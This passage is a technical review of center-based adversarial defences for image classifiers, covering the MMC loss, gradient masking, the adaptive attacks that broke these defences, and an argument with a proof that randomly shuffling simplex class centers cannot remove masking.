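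Several research groups have built defences on a geometric argument about these centers. If each class forms a tight cluster and the centers are far apart, an attacker has to move a feature vector a long way before another center becomes the closest. The argument is correct about distances between features, but attackers change pixels, and a small change to the pixels can still move the features a long way.

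### Distance between features and distance between images

Suppose the centers are a distance D apart and an image's feature vector lies a distance r from its own center. Any point that is at least as close to another center is at least D/2 from its own, so the attacker must move the feature vector by at least D/2 − r. How large a pixel change this takes depends on how strongly the network amplifies changes. The Lipschitz constant, Λ, is the smallest number for which

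‖v(x′) − v(x)‖ ≤ Λ · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of images. The attacker therefore needs a pixel change of at least

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ (D/2 − r) / Λ

Without a limit on Λ, this bound can be arbitrarily close to zero. Moving the centers apart doesn't help by itself, because a network can reach centers ten times as far apart by multiplying its last-layer weights by ten. D and Λ then both grow tenfold, and every adversarial example still works.

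The best-known defence of this kind places its ten centers about 14.9 apart. A budget of 8/255 on each of 3,072 pixel values lets an attacker move an image by up to 1.74 in ordinary (ℓ₂) distance. Even if every feature vector lay exactly on its center, the bound would rule out an attack only if Λ were below 7.45/1.74, or about 4.3.

Training on clean images doesn't enforce such a limit, because the loss depends only on the features of the training images. Suppose two images of different classes are 10 apart in pixel space and their feature vectors are 14.9 apart. Between the images, one network's features could change evenly, at a slope of about 1.5, while another's could stay constant except for a jump within a distance of 0.1, at a slope of about 150. Both networks have the same training loss, but if the jump is right next to one of the images, a tiny change to that image is enough to fool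 the second network.

### Centers learned during training

Yandong Wen and colleagues introduced center loss in 2016 for face recognition. *Center Loss Regularization for Continual Learning* (2021) explains the motive: features trained with softmax alone separate the classes but often vary widely within each class. Center loss penalises that variation:

L_center = ½ ‖v(x) − μ_y‖²

Here y is the true class. The centers are not known in advance, so the algorithm updates them from the features in each batch of training images. This makes it possible to cheat. If the network maps every image to zero, the centers follow and the loss disappears. As *Angular Learning* (2019) notes, center loss therefore needs the softmax loss beside it to keep the classes apart. A weight λ sets the balance between the two:

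L = L_cross-entropy + λ · L_center

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (2018) applied this combination to adversarial examples and reported higher accuracy under attack than with cross-entropy alone. In a later test on CIFAR-10, center loss gave hardly any benefit. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, a network with center loss had 4.3% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary network.

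### Centers fixed before training

That test comes from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, who proposed fixing the centers before training. Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss has the same formula as center loss:

L_MMC = ½ ‖v(x) − μ_y‖²

The MMC loss, by contrast, keeps its centers fixed. It needs no added cross-entropy term because the features can't collapse to a single point when the centers don't move.

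All the centers have the same length, C, which the designer chooses. Their directions follow from a criterion: make the largest inner product μᵢ · μⱼ between two different centers as small as possible. This maximises the smallest angle between any two centers. The solution follows from the fact that the squared length of the sum of all k centers can't be negative:

‖μ₁ + … + μₖ‖² = k·C² + (sum of μᵢ · μⱼ over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j) ≥ 0

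There are k(k − 1) such pairs, so their average inner product is at least −C²/(k − 1), and the largest can't be below the average. The best arrangement gives every pair exactly this value. All centers are then equally far apart, with a squared distance of

D² = 2C² · k/(k − 1)

Such a set of points is a regular simplex. With two classes it is a pair of opposite points, with three an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. It fits into the feature space if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of features. The algorithm puts the first center on the first axis, then chooses each new center's coordinates to give the required inner products with the earlier ones. Ten classes use only nine coordinates, so the other 55 features of a ResNet-32 are zero in every center and don't affect which center is closest.

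The arrangement comes from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, by Pang, Du and Zhu (2018). They modelled each class as a round Gaussian cloud and proved that, to a close approximation, a regular simplex maximises the distance from the clouds to the nearest decision boundary. They acknowledge that images are unlikely to form such clouds in pixel space, so they train a network to produce them in feature space. The guarantee applies only to changes in the features, because the theorem measures distance in the space where the clouds lie.

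The 2018 method still trained with softmax and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so moving a feature vector further out can keep lowering its loss, and the clusters spread. The 2019 paper dropped the softmax from training to prevent this. It also gave a new reason for wanting tight clusters. Earlier theory suggested that robust classifiers need much more training data than ordinary ones, so Pang and colleagues hoped to make better use of the existing data by packing the features densely, giving each one many neighbours of its own class.

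They prove that where the MMC loss equals ℓ, the density of a class's training features is proportional to p(ℓ)/ℓ^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features and p(ℓ) describes how common that loss value is among the class's examples. With 64 features, halving the loss multiplies the density by about three billion if p stays the same. The images themselves remain as far apart as before, so this theorem doesn't limit Λ either.

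### Why a center norm of 10 can make the gradient vanish

Pang and colleagues used C = 10. With ten classes, the squared distance between centers is 2 · 100 · 10/9, or about 222. To obtain probabilities from an MMC network, one can apply the softmax to logits based on distance:

zᵢ = −½ ‖v(x) − μᵢ‖²

If a feature vector lies exactly on its center, the true class's logit is 0 and every other logit is about −111. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic all nine round to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and PGD doesn't change the input.

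The logit gap grows with the square of the center norm, C. With ten classes and C = 5, the gap would be 27.8 and each wrong class would have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which PGD could easily use. The probability rounds to zero once C exceeds about 9.7.

Real features fall somewhat short of their centers. If a feature vector is 90% of the way from the origin to its center, the gap is 100 and the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a computer can store only imprecisely. Features much closer to the origin leave a usable gradient. A cross-entropy attack can therefore succeed on some images and stall on others.

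Pang and colleagues attacked the MMC loss itself instead. In the untargeted attack, PGD increased the loss for the true class. In the targeted attack, it reduced the loss for a chosen wrong class t. These two losses push the feature vector in very different ways. The following table shows the push at the exact center, with C = 10:

| What the attack does | Direction of the push | Size at the center |
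|---|---|---|
| Increases cross-entropy | Towards the other centers, weighted by probability | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Increases the MMC loss for the true class | Away from the true center, in whatever direction the feature already leans | 0 |
| Reduces the MMC loss for class t | Straight towards the center of t | 14.9 |
| Reduces the MMC loss for t minus that for the true class | Parallel to the line from the true center to that of t | 14.9 |

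Features rarely sit exactly on their centers, so the untargeted attack on the MMC loss usually has some gradient to follow, but that gradient may not lead toward another class. If the attack pushes a feature vector from its center straight outward until it is twice as far from the origin, the loss rises from 0 to 50, yet the true center is still the closest. Halfway between two centers, where the prediction is about to change, the loss is only 27.8. A high MMC loss is therefore a poor sign that the attack is close to success.

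In their appendix, Pang and colleagues describe the loss for the true class as the best choice for reducing confidence in that class, and the difference of two losses as the best choice for causing a mistake. But they used the difference only in the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest successful change. For PGD and their black-box attacks, they used the MMC loss for a single class.

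### The reported robustness of the MMC loss

The CIFAR-10 results in 2019 looked impressive for a method that cost almost nothing extra to train. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-32, with 50-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 1 or less | 3.6 |
| Center loss with cross-entropy | 92.8 | 1 or less | 4.3 |
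| Simplex centers with softmax (the 2018 method) | 92.4 | 1 or less | 9.7 |
| MMC loss | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial training with MMC loss | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 |

A variant with randomly placed centers scored between the 2018 method and the full MMC loss. Accuracy was higher under ten steps of PGD, at 36.0% for the untargeted attack. Pang and colleagues also ran 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had levelled off by 50 steps.

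To check for masking, they used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and comparing the results. Its batch size is the number of random directions it averages. As the batch size rose, the accuracy of the MMC network fell:

| SPSA batch size | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 57.0% | 69.0% |
| 4,096 | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| 8,192 | 37.0% | 49.0% |

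With the largest batch, accuracy under the untargeted black-box attack was close to the 36.0% that remained under ten-step PGD. Pang and colleagues concluded that the black-box attack was converging on the white-box one and that gradient masking hadn't caused the robustness.

Their evidence suggests only that the gradient of the MMC loss was accurate. SPSA estimated the slope of the same loss that PGD had followed, and the two attacks' results agreed. But an accurate gradient of an unsuitable loss still points an attack in the wrong direction, and a black-box attack can't reveal this mistake if it uses the same loss as the white-box attack.

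The C&W attack, which uses a better loss, had already given a less favourable result. It fooled the MMC network with changes whose average ℓ₂ length was 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the adversarially trained one in the table. A budget of 8/255 allows changes up to ten times as long as 0.17. A short ℓ₂ change can still break that budget by altering a few pixels by more than 8/255, but an average of 0.17 is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the images resisting every attack.

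### How the defence failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. They chose the MMC loss to represent the many defences that replace cross-entropy during training.

They first checked the logits and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. The squared distance between centers is 222, so these values match logits that use the full squared distance, without the factor of one half, when features fall slightly short of their targets. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, so their scale was part of the problem, but correcting it wasn't enough.

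They then ignored the softmax and attacked the rule by which the network classifies. For each wrong class i, they ran gradient descent on

‖v(x) − μᵢ‖²

and counted the image as broken if any of these attempts changed the prediction. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy dropped below 0.5%.

Apart from the factor of one half, this is the loss that Pang and colleagues had used in their targeted attack, which left 26.6% accuracy. As described, the two attacks differ mainly in the number of targets. An attack with one target per image may fail to push an image towards "truck" when pushing it towards "cat" would have succeeded easily. The number and size of the steps may also explain some of the gap. Pang and colleagues did adapt their attacks to the defence, though not well enough, and their paper describes the attacks on the MMC loss in detail. Tramèr and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that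 it contained no analysis of adaptive attacks.

The geometry of the simplex helps explain why aiming at one center works better than dividing the logits. When the logits are divided by a very large number, cross-entropy pushes the feature vector towards all the wrong classes at once, which in a regular simplex means towards the origin. A feature vector that starts on its own center has to move 10 units in that direction before the prediction changes, but only 7.45 units if it moves straight towards another center.

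Division worked much better in Croce and Hein's test on the ResNet-110, a deeper MMC network, where it cut accuracy from 90.2% to as little as 2.5%. Their attack had barely moved before division was applied, while Tramèr and colleagues started from an attack that already fooled the network on three out of four images. The share of apparent robustness attributed to vanishing gradients therefore depends on the attack used for comparison. Both networks kept less than 1% accuracy under the best attacks.

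### Orthogonal centers

A year later, Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed centers at right angles to one another. To avoid the unused features of the simplex construction, they gave every coordinate the same size, positive or negative. They kept the squared-distance loss and a center norm of 10. The centers are 14.1 apart, only slightly closer than in the simplex.

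They also tested the network with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had built this set of attacks from two versions of PGD, the FAB attack and a black-box method called Square Attack. In a test of more than 50 classifiers, it had lowered the published robust accuracy of 13 by more than ten percentage points. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
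|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal centers, clean images only | 92.62% | 78.85% | 0.00% |
| Orthogonal centers, adversarial training | 81.21% | 46.39% | 43.64% |
| MMC loss, adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.00% | 43.48% |

The network trained only on clean images was by far the most robust of the three against PGD, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. The center norm likely explains the difference. If the logits are the inner products of the feature vector with the centers, a feature exactly on its center has a logit gap of 10², or 100, and the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. Xu and colleagues nevertheless suggested this version as an acceptable temporary defence when computing power is limited, because it protected the network against "most typical attacks".

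The centers made little difference when combined with adversarial training. In the same study, ordinary adversarial training had 42.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best version with orthogonal centers had 44.41%.

### The Gaussian simplex loss

The Gaussian class-conditional simplex (GCCS) loss also fixes its centers before training. The network has one output per class, and the center of class i lies on the i-th axis at a distance of 70 from the origin, so any two centers are about 99 apart. Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond cross-entropy* that equal distances between classes would leave no "short path" from one class to another, so an attack would have to be much stronger.

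The MMC loss pulls each image towards its center, whereas GCCS works on whole batches. It computes the mean and covariance of each class's outputs and compares them with those of a Gaussian around the class's center, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Another term controls the tails of the distribution, where stray images would otherwise end up. The network predicts the class with the largest output. If an attacker applies the softmax to these outputs, an image exactly on its center has a logit gap of 70 and a wrong-class probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹, which is small enough to distort the cross-entropy gradient but not to make it zero.

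The tests in the 2020 paper were weak. PGD ran for only five steps, and the budget on CIFAR-10 went no higher than 0.006, or about 1.5/255. The extended version, *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023), raised the budget to 0.06 but kept the five steps. It added FGSM, SPSA and DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still around 85% under PGD at budgets of 0.04 and above, but it was about 57% under SPSA at a budget of only 0.02.

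A black-box attack with half the budget should not do more damage than a white-box one, so the two figures would be a clear sign of masking if they came from the same network. But Ali and colleagues used two networks for CIFAR-10 and don't say which one they attacked with SPSA. The 85% figure must come from the larger network, since the smaller one classified only 83% of clean images correctly.

The published tests of GCCS didn't include AutoAttack or an attack that aims at each wrong center in turn. Five attack steps are also too few for a fair test, since the MMC network's accuracy fell by another 11 points between ten steps and 50. The published results therefore don't establish that GCCS makes a network robust, and two similar defences failed almost completely under stronger attacks.

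### Prototypes combined with adversarial training

More recent work uses centers to supplement adversarial training instead of replacing it. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Adv-DPNP, in which the centers are called prototypes. The network learns the prototypes during training and also uses them as the weights of its last layer.

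The loss combines cross-entropy with three other terms. One pulls features towards their class's prototype, another pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, and the third penalises differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images. Perturbed images update only the part of the network that computes features. Only clean images update the prototypes, so an attack during training can't move them.

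The prototypes have a length of 40, so plain inner products would produce very large logits. Adv-DPNP divides the inner products by 40, so a feature vector that reached its prototype would have a logit gap of about 44 instead of almost 1,800, and cross-entropy would still have a usable gradient.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues checked for masking on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

- They increased the perturbation budget, and accuracy fell steadily until PGD succeeded on every image.
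- They increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500, which lowered accuracy from 53.33% to 52.45%.
- They increased the number of random starts from 1 to 20, which lowered accuracy from 53.25% to 52.79%.
- They attacked the method's own combined loss, which left 53.39%, compared with 53.68% for cross-entropy.

AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to 49.18%, about 4.5 points below the PGD result. The drop was the same size for ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that the prototypes didn't add any masking. They also didn't add much robustness, since ordinary adversarial training kept 48.20% under AutoAttack and TRADES kept 49.00%. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP had the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks but came third under AutoAttack, with 25.39% against 25.73% for the best method. Differences this small could come from the random seed.

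The same study measured how well each network separated its classes in feature space. The table gives the results for clean CIFAR-10 images. A lower spread ratio means tighter classes relative to the distance between them. A higher separation ratio means the nearest center of another class is further away relative to a feature's typical distance from its own center.

| Training | Spread ratio | Separation ratio | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
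|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.029 | 0.577 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 0.082 | 0.599 | 48.20% |
| TRADES | 0.156 | 0.796 | 49.00% |
| Adv-DPNP | 0.059 | 1.681 | 49.18% |

Neither measure predicts robustness. The standard network had the tightest classes by the spread ratio but no robust accuracy. Adv-DPNP had almost three times the separation ratio of ordinary adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was only one percentage point higher. The networks differed much more in how far their features moved under attack. When Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured the spread ratio on images perturbed by PGD, it grew about twentyfold in the standard network, to 0.597. It doubled with ordinary adversarial training and grew by less than half with Adv-DPNP.

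## Why would assigning centers to classes at random avoid gradient masking?

A center-based defence needs a rule for assigning centers to classes. The designer might follow the order of the labels, or use each class's average as its center. Shuffling replaces that rule with a random permutation, which the designer draws once before training and then keeps. No published paper appears to propose this as a remedy for gradient masking, though researchers have permuted centers for other reasons. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of why it might help.

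### The argument for shuffling

The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) estimates a center for each class from the whole data set and classifies by distance to these centers. If a center is the average of a class's images, it already points in the same direction as those images. A network can then get closer to its targets by amplifying the input, without learning anything about the classes. Amplification inflates the logits, and very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

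Now suppose the designer gives each class some other class's center. Amplifying an image no longer moves it towards its target, so the network has to learn a real mapping from images to centers. This is meant to keep the logits moderate and the gradients useful.

A linear example with two classes shows the appeal. Let each input be a single number, with class A averaging +1 and class B averaging −1. The network has one weight, w, and computes the feature v(x) = w·x. The designer takes the directions of the centers from the class averages but gives them a length of 10, so A's center is +10 and B's is −10. For an input at its class average, the squared-distance loss is

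L = ½ (w − 10)²

If the designer swaps the two centers, it becomes

L = ½ (w + 10)²

With logits of −½ (v − μ)² for each center μ, as in the MMC defence, the losses and margins are:

| Weight w | Loss, original centers | Margin, original centers | Loss, swapped centers | Margin, swapped centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 20 | 60.5 | −20 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | −200 |
| −10 | 200 | −200 | 0 | 200 |

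With the original centers, a network that starts at w = 1 already classifies both averages correctly, and training only raises w to 10. The probability of the wrong class drops from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so PGD with cross-entropy can't move the input. The decision boundary stays at x = 0, so the network is no harder to fool than before.

With the swapped centers, turning up the amplifier raises the loss from 60.5 to 200. As expected from the argument, amplification alone no longer lowers the loss.

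The example depends on the length of the centers. With centers at +1 and −1, the network would have reached zero loss at w = 1, with a margin of only 2. Class averages therefore lead to amplification only when another factor makes amplification reduce the loss, such as centers much longer than the inputs, or the use of cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the features grow.

### How a network gets round the swap

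The last row of the table shows the problem with the argument. Gradient descent on the swapped loss pushes w down from 1, through zero, to −10, so the network computes v(x) = −10x. It amplifies the input as much as before but flips its sign. The margin is again 200, the gradient is again zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the decision boundary is still at x = 0.

The swap could prevent this only if the network were unable to reverse a sign. If w had to be zero or positive, the best choice would be w = 0, which sends every input to the same point. The logits would be small, but the network's accuracy would be no better than chance.

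A larger linear layer can send each class average to any center the designer likes, as long as the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. CIFAR-10 has ten class averages in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so this condition is easy to meet. On photographs, amplification alone isn't enough, because many images lie closer to another class's average than to their own, and scaling everything up doesn't change that. The network therefore has to learn more than scaling, whether or not the designer shuffles the centers.

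Some architectures restrict which assignments a network can learn. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) describes a classifier that moves each input along a continuous path towards a preset target for its class. According to the paper, any fixed set of distinct targets is suitable, but the paths can't cross. If one class forms a disc and another forms a ring around it, the inner class can't get out to its target, and training produces a false target inside the ring. On a line, the same rule would make the two-class swap impossible, since the classes would have to pass through each other. A random assignment could therefore be impossible for such a network to learn, but that wouldn't make the network robust.

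A random draw may also leave some or all of the alignment intact. With two classes, half of all draws change nothing. With ten, about 63% leave at least one class with its original center. Breaking the alignment for every class requires rejecting those draws. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026), a study of recognition with fixed class prototypes, uses only permutations that give every class a different prototype in its control experiments.

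### Why a permutation can't shrink the logits

Shuffling changes the owners of the centers, but the centers themselves stay where they were. Every center keeps its length, and the set of distances between centers stays the same. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* relies on this property to isolate the effect of the assignment. If the rows of a matrix G are the class prototypes and P is a permutation matrix, the shuffled prototypes are PG, and their inner products are

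(PG)(PG)ᵀ = P (GGᵀ) Pᵀ

The right-hand side contains the same numbers as GGᵀ in a different order.

These distances set the scale of the logits in a center-based network. If the feature vector of an image from class i lies on the center μᵢ, the image's margin over class j is ½‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖². In the MMC defence this margin is about 111 for every pair of classes, and permuting the centers cannot make it smaller. To get smaller logits, a designer has to shorten the centers or divide the logits.

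The MMC defence is also a counterexample to the idea that alignment with the data causes the masking. Pang and colleagues fixed its centers before training without using any images, so which class gets which center has nothing to do with what the classes look like. Randomly permuting the centers would hardly make the assignment more arbitrary. Yet Croce and Hein showed, by dividing the logits of the ResNet-110 version, that it had severe masking.

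Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, also placed their prototypes before training, using gradient descent to push them apart without any image data. Their ResNet-18, trained only on clean images, classified 92.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and kept 51.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 48.4% under 100. These figures are weak evidence of real robustness, because other center-based networks trained that way have scored well under PGD and then failed under better attacks. Assigning prototypes to classes without the data is no reason to trust the figures more.

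Shuffling might still reduce the logits indirectly. If the new assignment is harder to learn, the features may fall short of their centers, which would make the margins smaller. In the MMC defence, a feature vector that has gone a fraction f of the way from the origin to its center has a margin of about 111·f. The margin must be below 87 for 32-bit arithmetic to store the wrong class's probability at full precision, so the features would have to fall short by more than a fifth of the distance. With simplex centers there is no reason to expect such a shortfall, because every assignment is equally easy to learn.

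### Why shuffling a regular simplex changes nothing

The centers of a regular simplex are all the same distance from the origin and from each other, so any permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the feature space. The network's last linear layer can incorporate that transformation into its weights.

With three classes, the centers form an equilateral triangle around the origin. Swapping two corners reflects the triangle in the line through the third, and moving every corner one place round rotates it by 120 degrees. With any number of classes, shuffling the centers likewise amounts to a rotation, a reflection, or both.

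To prove it, start with a swap of two centers, μ₁ and μ₂, which are a distance D apart. Let n = (μ₁ − μ₂)/D be the unit vector from the second to the first, and define the reflection

R(v) = v − 2(n·v) n

Because the two centers have the same length, n·μ₁ = D/2. The reflection therefore sends μ₁ to μ₁ − D·n, which is μ₂, and it sends μ₂ back to μ₁. For any third center μ₃,

n·μ₃ = (μ₁·μ₃ − μ₂·μ₃)/D = 0

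because all pairs of centers have the same inner product. The reflection leaves μ₃ where it is, so it swaps the first two centers and moves no others. Any permutation π is a series of swaps, so a series of such reflections carries it out. Their combination is a matrix Q that preserves all lengths and angles and sends each μᵢ to μ_π(i).

Now suppose that the network ends with a linear layer, v(x) = W·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the layer before it. Replace W with QW and b with Qb. The new feature vector is Q·v(x), and its distance from the new center of class i is

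‖Q·v(x) − μ_π(i)‖ = ‖Q·(v(x) − μᵢ)‖ = ‖v(x) − μᵢ‖

The distance from each class's new center equals the old distance from its old center. This holds for every image, including images that an attacker has changed, so each class has the same logit as before. The two networks therefore have the same loss, the same gradient with respect to the pixels and the same adversarial examples. If the gradient was zero before the shuffle, it is still zero.

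The result fits what mathematicians already know about these arrangements, which machine-learning papers call simplex equiangular tight frames. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) writes the general simplex with a free scale factor and a free rotation. *POUR* (2025) proves that the arrangement that maximizes the smallest angle between classes is unique up to rotation and reflection. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) uses the fact that the arrangement's definition depends only on inner products.

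The two networks also stay matched during training. If one starts with last-layer weights W and the other with QW, each ordinary gradient descent update to the second network's last layer is Q times the update to the first's, and all earlier layers receive identical updates. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) uses this symmetry to keep training targets private. The owner of a data set multiplies the targets and the last layer by a secret random rotation before sending them to a server, which trains the network as usual without seeing the true targets.

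In practice, two training runs start from different random weights. If the designer draws the last layer's weights from the same Gaussian distribution, W and QW are equally likely starting points, so shuffling doesn't change the chance of any outcome. Other initial distributions, or an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each weight's update separately, can make the match less exact. This could cause small differences between runs, but it gives no reason to expect the shuffled network to have better gradients. Pang and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which preserves the match exactly.

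The proof uses only two properties of the centers, their equal lengths and the equal distances between them, so it also covers the orthogonal centers of Xu, Li and Yang and the GCCS centers of Ali and colleagues, which lie on separate axes. It also requires a linear layer just before the features, because features that came straight from ReLU units could never be negative, and the network might be unable to carry out the rotation.

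### When the assignment does matter

Unevenly spaced centers don't have this symmetry. Take three centers on a line, at 0, 1 and 10. A feature lying exactly on its center has the following margin over its closest rival:

| Center | Closest other center | Margin | Probability of the closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 40.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The assignment decides which two classes are neighbours and which is isolated, and so where masking occurs. If the designer doubles all the coordinates, the isolated center is 18 from its closest rival and has a margin of 162. The cross-entropy gradient for that class is then zero in 32-bit arithmetic, while the other two classes, with margins of 2, still have large gradients. If trucks have the isolated center, PGD stalls on trucks. After a shuffle, it may stall on cats instead, because shuffling can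 move the masking to another class but doesn't remove it.

The assignment can also change the network's real robustness, for better or worse. Suppose the inputs themselves lie on the same line, with cats at 0, dogs at 1 and trucks at 10, and the centers are these class averages. The function v(x) = x fits them perfectly and puts the boundary between cats and dogs at 0.5, so an attacker has to move a typical cat by 0.5.

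Now swap the centers of dogs and trucks. The network must send 0 to 0, 1 to 10 and 10 to 1. No straight line does this, and the best-fitting one sends all three classes closest to the truck center. The network needs a curve, so here the shuffle really does rule out simple amplification. The gentlest such curve rises from 0 to 10 between cats and dogs and then falls slowly towards trucks:

| | Original centers | Dogs and trucks swapped |
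|---|---|---|
| Slope between cats and dogs | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest change that fools the network on a typical cat | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Resulting prediction | Dog | Truck |

The feature has to pass the truck center at 1 on its way from the cat center to the dog center, so a change of 0.05 is enough to make the network label a cat as a truck. The mapping it has learned is real but ten times easier to attack. With a different starting assignment, the same shuffle could have improved robustness, because a random draw doesn't favour either outcome.

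### What happens to accuracy when the classes are permuted

In *Regular Polytope Networks*, Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment on the effect of the assignment. They studied networks whose last layer has fixed weights, taken from the corners of a regular shape such as a simplex or a cube. Unlike an ordinary network, these networks can't adjust their last layer if two similar classes end up in awkward positions, so they wanted to know whether some assignments were harder to learn than others.

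They drew 500 random permutations of the labels for each of three data sets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained a new network for each permutation, 1,500 in all. They note that permuting the labels is equivalent to permuting the class vectors in the last layer. They trained every network for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and the experiment took five days on a machine with several graphics processors.

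They used a cube, which they considered the hardest of their shapes to train. Ten classes need a four-dimensional cube, which has 16 corners, so six stay empty. The cube also suits the question because its corners are unevenly spaced. Seen from its center, neighbouring corners are 60 degrees apart and opposite corners are 180 degrees apart. The simplex would have been a poor test because the symmetry proof already shows that permuting its corners has no effect.

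All 1,500 networks converged. Pernici and colleagues plot the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval and describe the average loss of accuracy as negligible. They show the spread only as curves and don't report figures for the best and worst permutations. The experiment also can't rule out rare bad assignments. If one permutation in a thousand were unusually hard, a sample of 500 would include none of them about 61% of the time.

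The result is weak evidence against the masking argument. If shuffled targets were much harder to reach, or forced the network to learn something quite different, accuracy would probably have changed. The training loss is also a cross-entropy loss that allows feature vectors of any length, so it rewards amplification under every assignment. But Pernici and colleagues measured only accuracy on clean images, which can be the same with or without masked gradients. They didn't attack the networks or report the size of the logits.

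The choice of assignment may still affect clean accuracy when someone chooses it deliberately. Saadabadi, Dabouei and colleagues, in *Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label-to-Prototype Assignment*, point out that the assignment is arbitrary for a simplex, where all pairs of prototypes are equally similar. They argue that this ignores real similarities, such as those between trucks and cars. They spread their prototypes as evenly as possible over a sphere and search for an assignment that puts similar classes near each other. The table compares the accuracy of their ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with that of an earlier method, HPN, which uses the names of the classes to guide the assignment:

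| Feature dimensions | HPN | Searched assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.1% | 57.21% |
| 25 | 63.0% | 64.63% |
| 50 | 64.7% | 66.22% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 62.85% |

The gain is largest with ten dimensions, where a hundred prototypes can't be equally far apart. With 100 dimensions they can be, if they form a simplex. The evenly spread prototypes come close to this arrangement, and the advantage disappears. We would expect this pattern from the symmetry proof, but the two methods differ in more than their assignments, so the search may not account for the whole gain.

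These results are compatible with those of Pernici and colleagues. Random assignments can all perform about equally well while a few carefully chosen assignments perform better, because the better ones are too rare to turn up in 500 draws. Shuffling unevenly spaced centers may therefore give lower accuracy than choosing a good assignment.

### Random positions are not a random assignment

An experiment by Pang and colleagues looks closer to the question because it includes attacks. They trained a version of the MMC defence with randomly placed centers, still of length 10, to find out how much the simplex arrangement contributed. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

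| Test | Simplex centers | Randomly placed centers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Untargeted PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 36.0 | 29.2 |
| Untargeted PGD, 50 steps, 8/255 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Targeted PGD, 50 steps, 8/255 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| Untargeted PGD, 50 steps, 16/255 | 17.5 | 11.6 |

The network with random centers scored lower in every attack. This does not show that shuffling weakens a defence, because the experiment moved the centers to new positions, which changed the distances between them. A permutation would have kept the same ten centers and the same distances. In the simplex, every pair of centers is 14.9 apart. Ten random centers of the same length in a 64-dimensional feature space are about 14.1 apart on average, but the closest pair is typically only about 12 apart, so some classes have a closer neighbour than they would in the simplex.

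Closer class centers also produce smaller logits. A distance of 12 gives a margin of about 72 between two classes, compared with 111 in the simplex, and 32-bit arithmetic can store the resulting probability of about 5 × 10⁻³². Random placement could therefore reduce masking for a few pairs of classes, which a permutation of the simplex can't do. The experiment wasn't set up to detect this, because the attacks used the MMC loss, which has no softmax and therefore no vanishing probabilities. Pang and colleagues would have had to run attacks with and without cross-entropy on both networks and compare the gaps to reveal this kind of masking.

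The scores are also only upper bounds, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke the simplex version almost completely. The 6.4-point difference under 50-step untargeted PGD may therefore reflect how much better that attack worked on one network than on the other, and the true robust accuracy of both could be close to zero.

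## What happens if centers are reshuffled during training or at prediction time?

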